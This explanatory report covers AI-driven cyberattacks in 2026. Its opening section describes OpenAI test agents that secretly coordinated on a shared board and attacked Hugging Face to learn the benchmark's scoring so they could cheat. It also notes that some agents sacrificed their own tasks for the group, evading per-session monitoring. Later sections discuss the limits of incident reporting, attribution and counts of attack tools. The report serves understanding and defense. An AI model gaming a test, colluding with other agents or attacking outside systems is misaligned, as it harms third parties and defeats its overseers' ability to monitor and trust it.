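In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents on the board, which is more than the investigators counted.

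Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for a way to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They could already produce the correct answers but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

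The agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test that scores each agent separately would miss this, as would a safeguard that monitors only one session at a time.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

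OpenAI claims, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. The claim is plausible because those safeguards were designed to block this sort of hacking and the agents were running without some of them. But Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved, so their work doesn't independently check the claim. Even if OpenAI is right, safeguards on customers' use of a model don't protect anyone when the developer runs it without them.

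### Why incident reports mislead

Most failed attacks leave no public trace, and few reports give both the number of attempts and the number of successes. Microsoft said only that most of Storm-0940's targeting was unsuccessful. The cryptocurrency campaign is an exception, but we know that it had 292 goals and earned nothing only because the operator left a database open. If similar failures are common, the published cases make AI attackers look more effective than they are.

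Successful attacks can also go unseen, and the best attackers are the least likely to appear in the data. The person who attacked the South Korean banks also left files exposed, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike reported the campaign. Amazon caught the key thieves when their agents sent their own records to decoy systems. These operators were careless, and more careful ones may work differently, with either more human supervision or less.

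Counts of ARTEX installations don't measure attacks either. The security company Censys found 1,465 consoles open to the internet, but about 650 were in two groups of identical machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran another tool that Censys classed as a threat. Some of the consoles may belong to security staff testing their own systems, although TechRadar calls them all malicious. Many other installations are probably hidden behind firewalls.

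Attribution is uncertain too. Amazon had only moderate confidence that Chinese-linked groups stole the keys. It relied on clues such as the language of the instructions, the computers' time zones and an order to leave targets in mainland China alone. Another group could imitate some of these. Attribution is even harder when spies, gangs and individuals share a framework, because they now leave similar traces. CrowdStrike thought that an individual in China, not a state group, probably attacked the South Korean banks.

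The companies that publish these reports also choose what to include. Anthropic selected its 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, and it sees only people who use Claude. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Check Point sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. Attacks may well have nearly tripled, but better detection could explain some of the rise, because CrowdStrike first publicly linked ARTEX to attacks on 7 October and investigators find more of what they have just learned to recognise.
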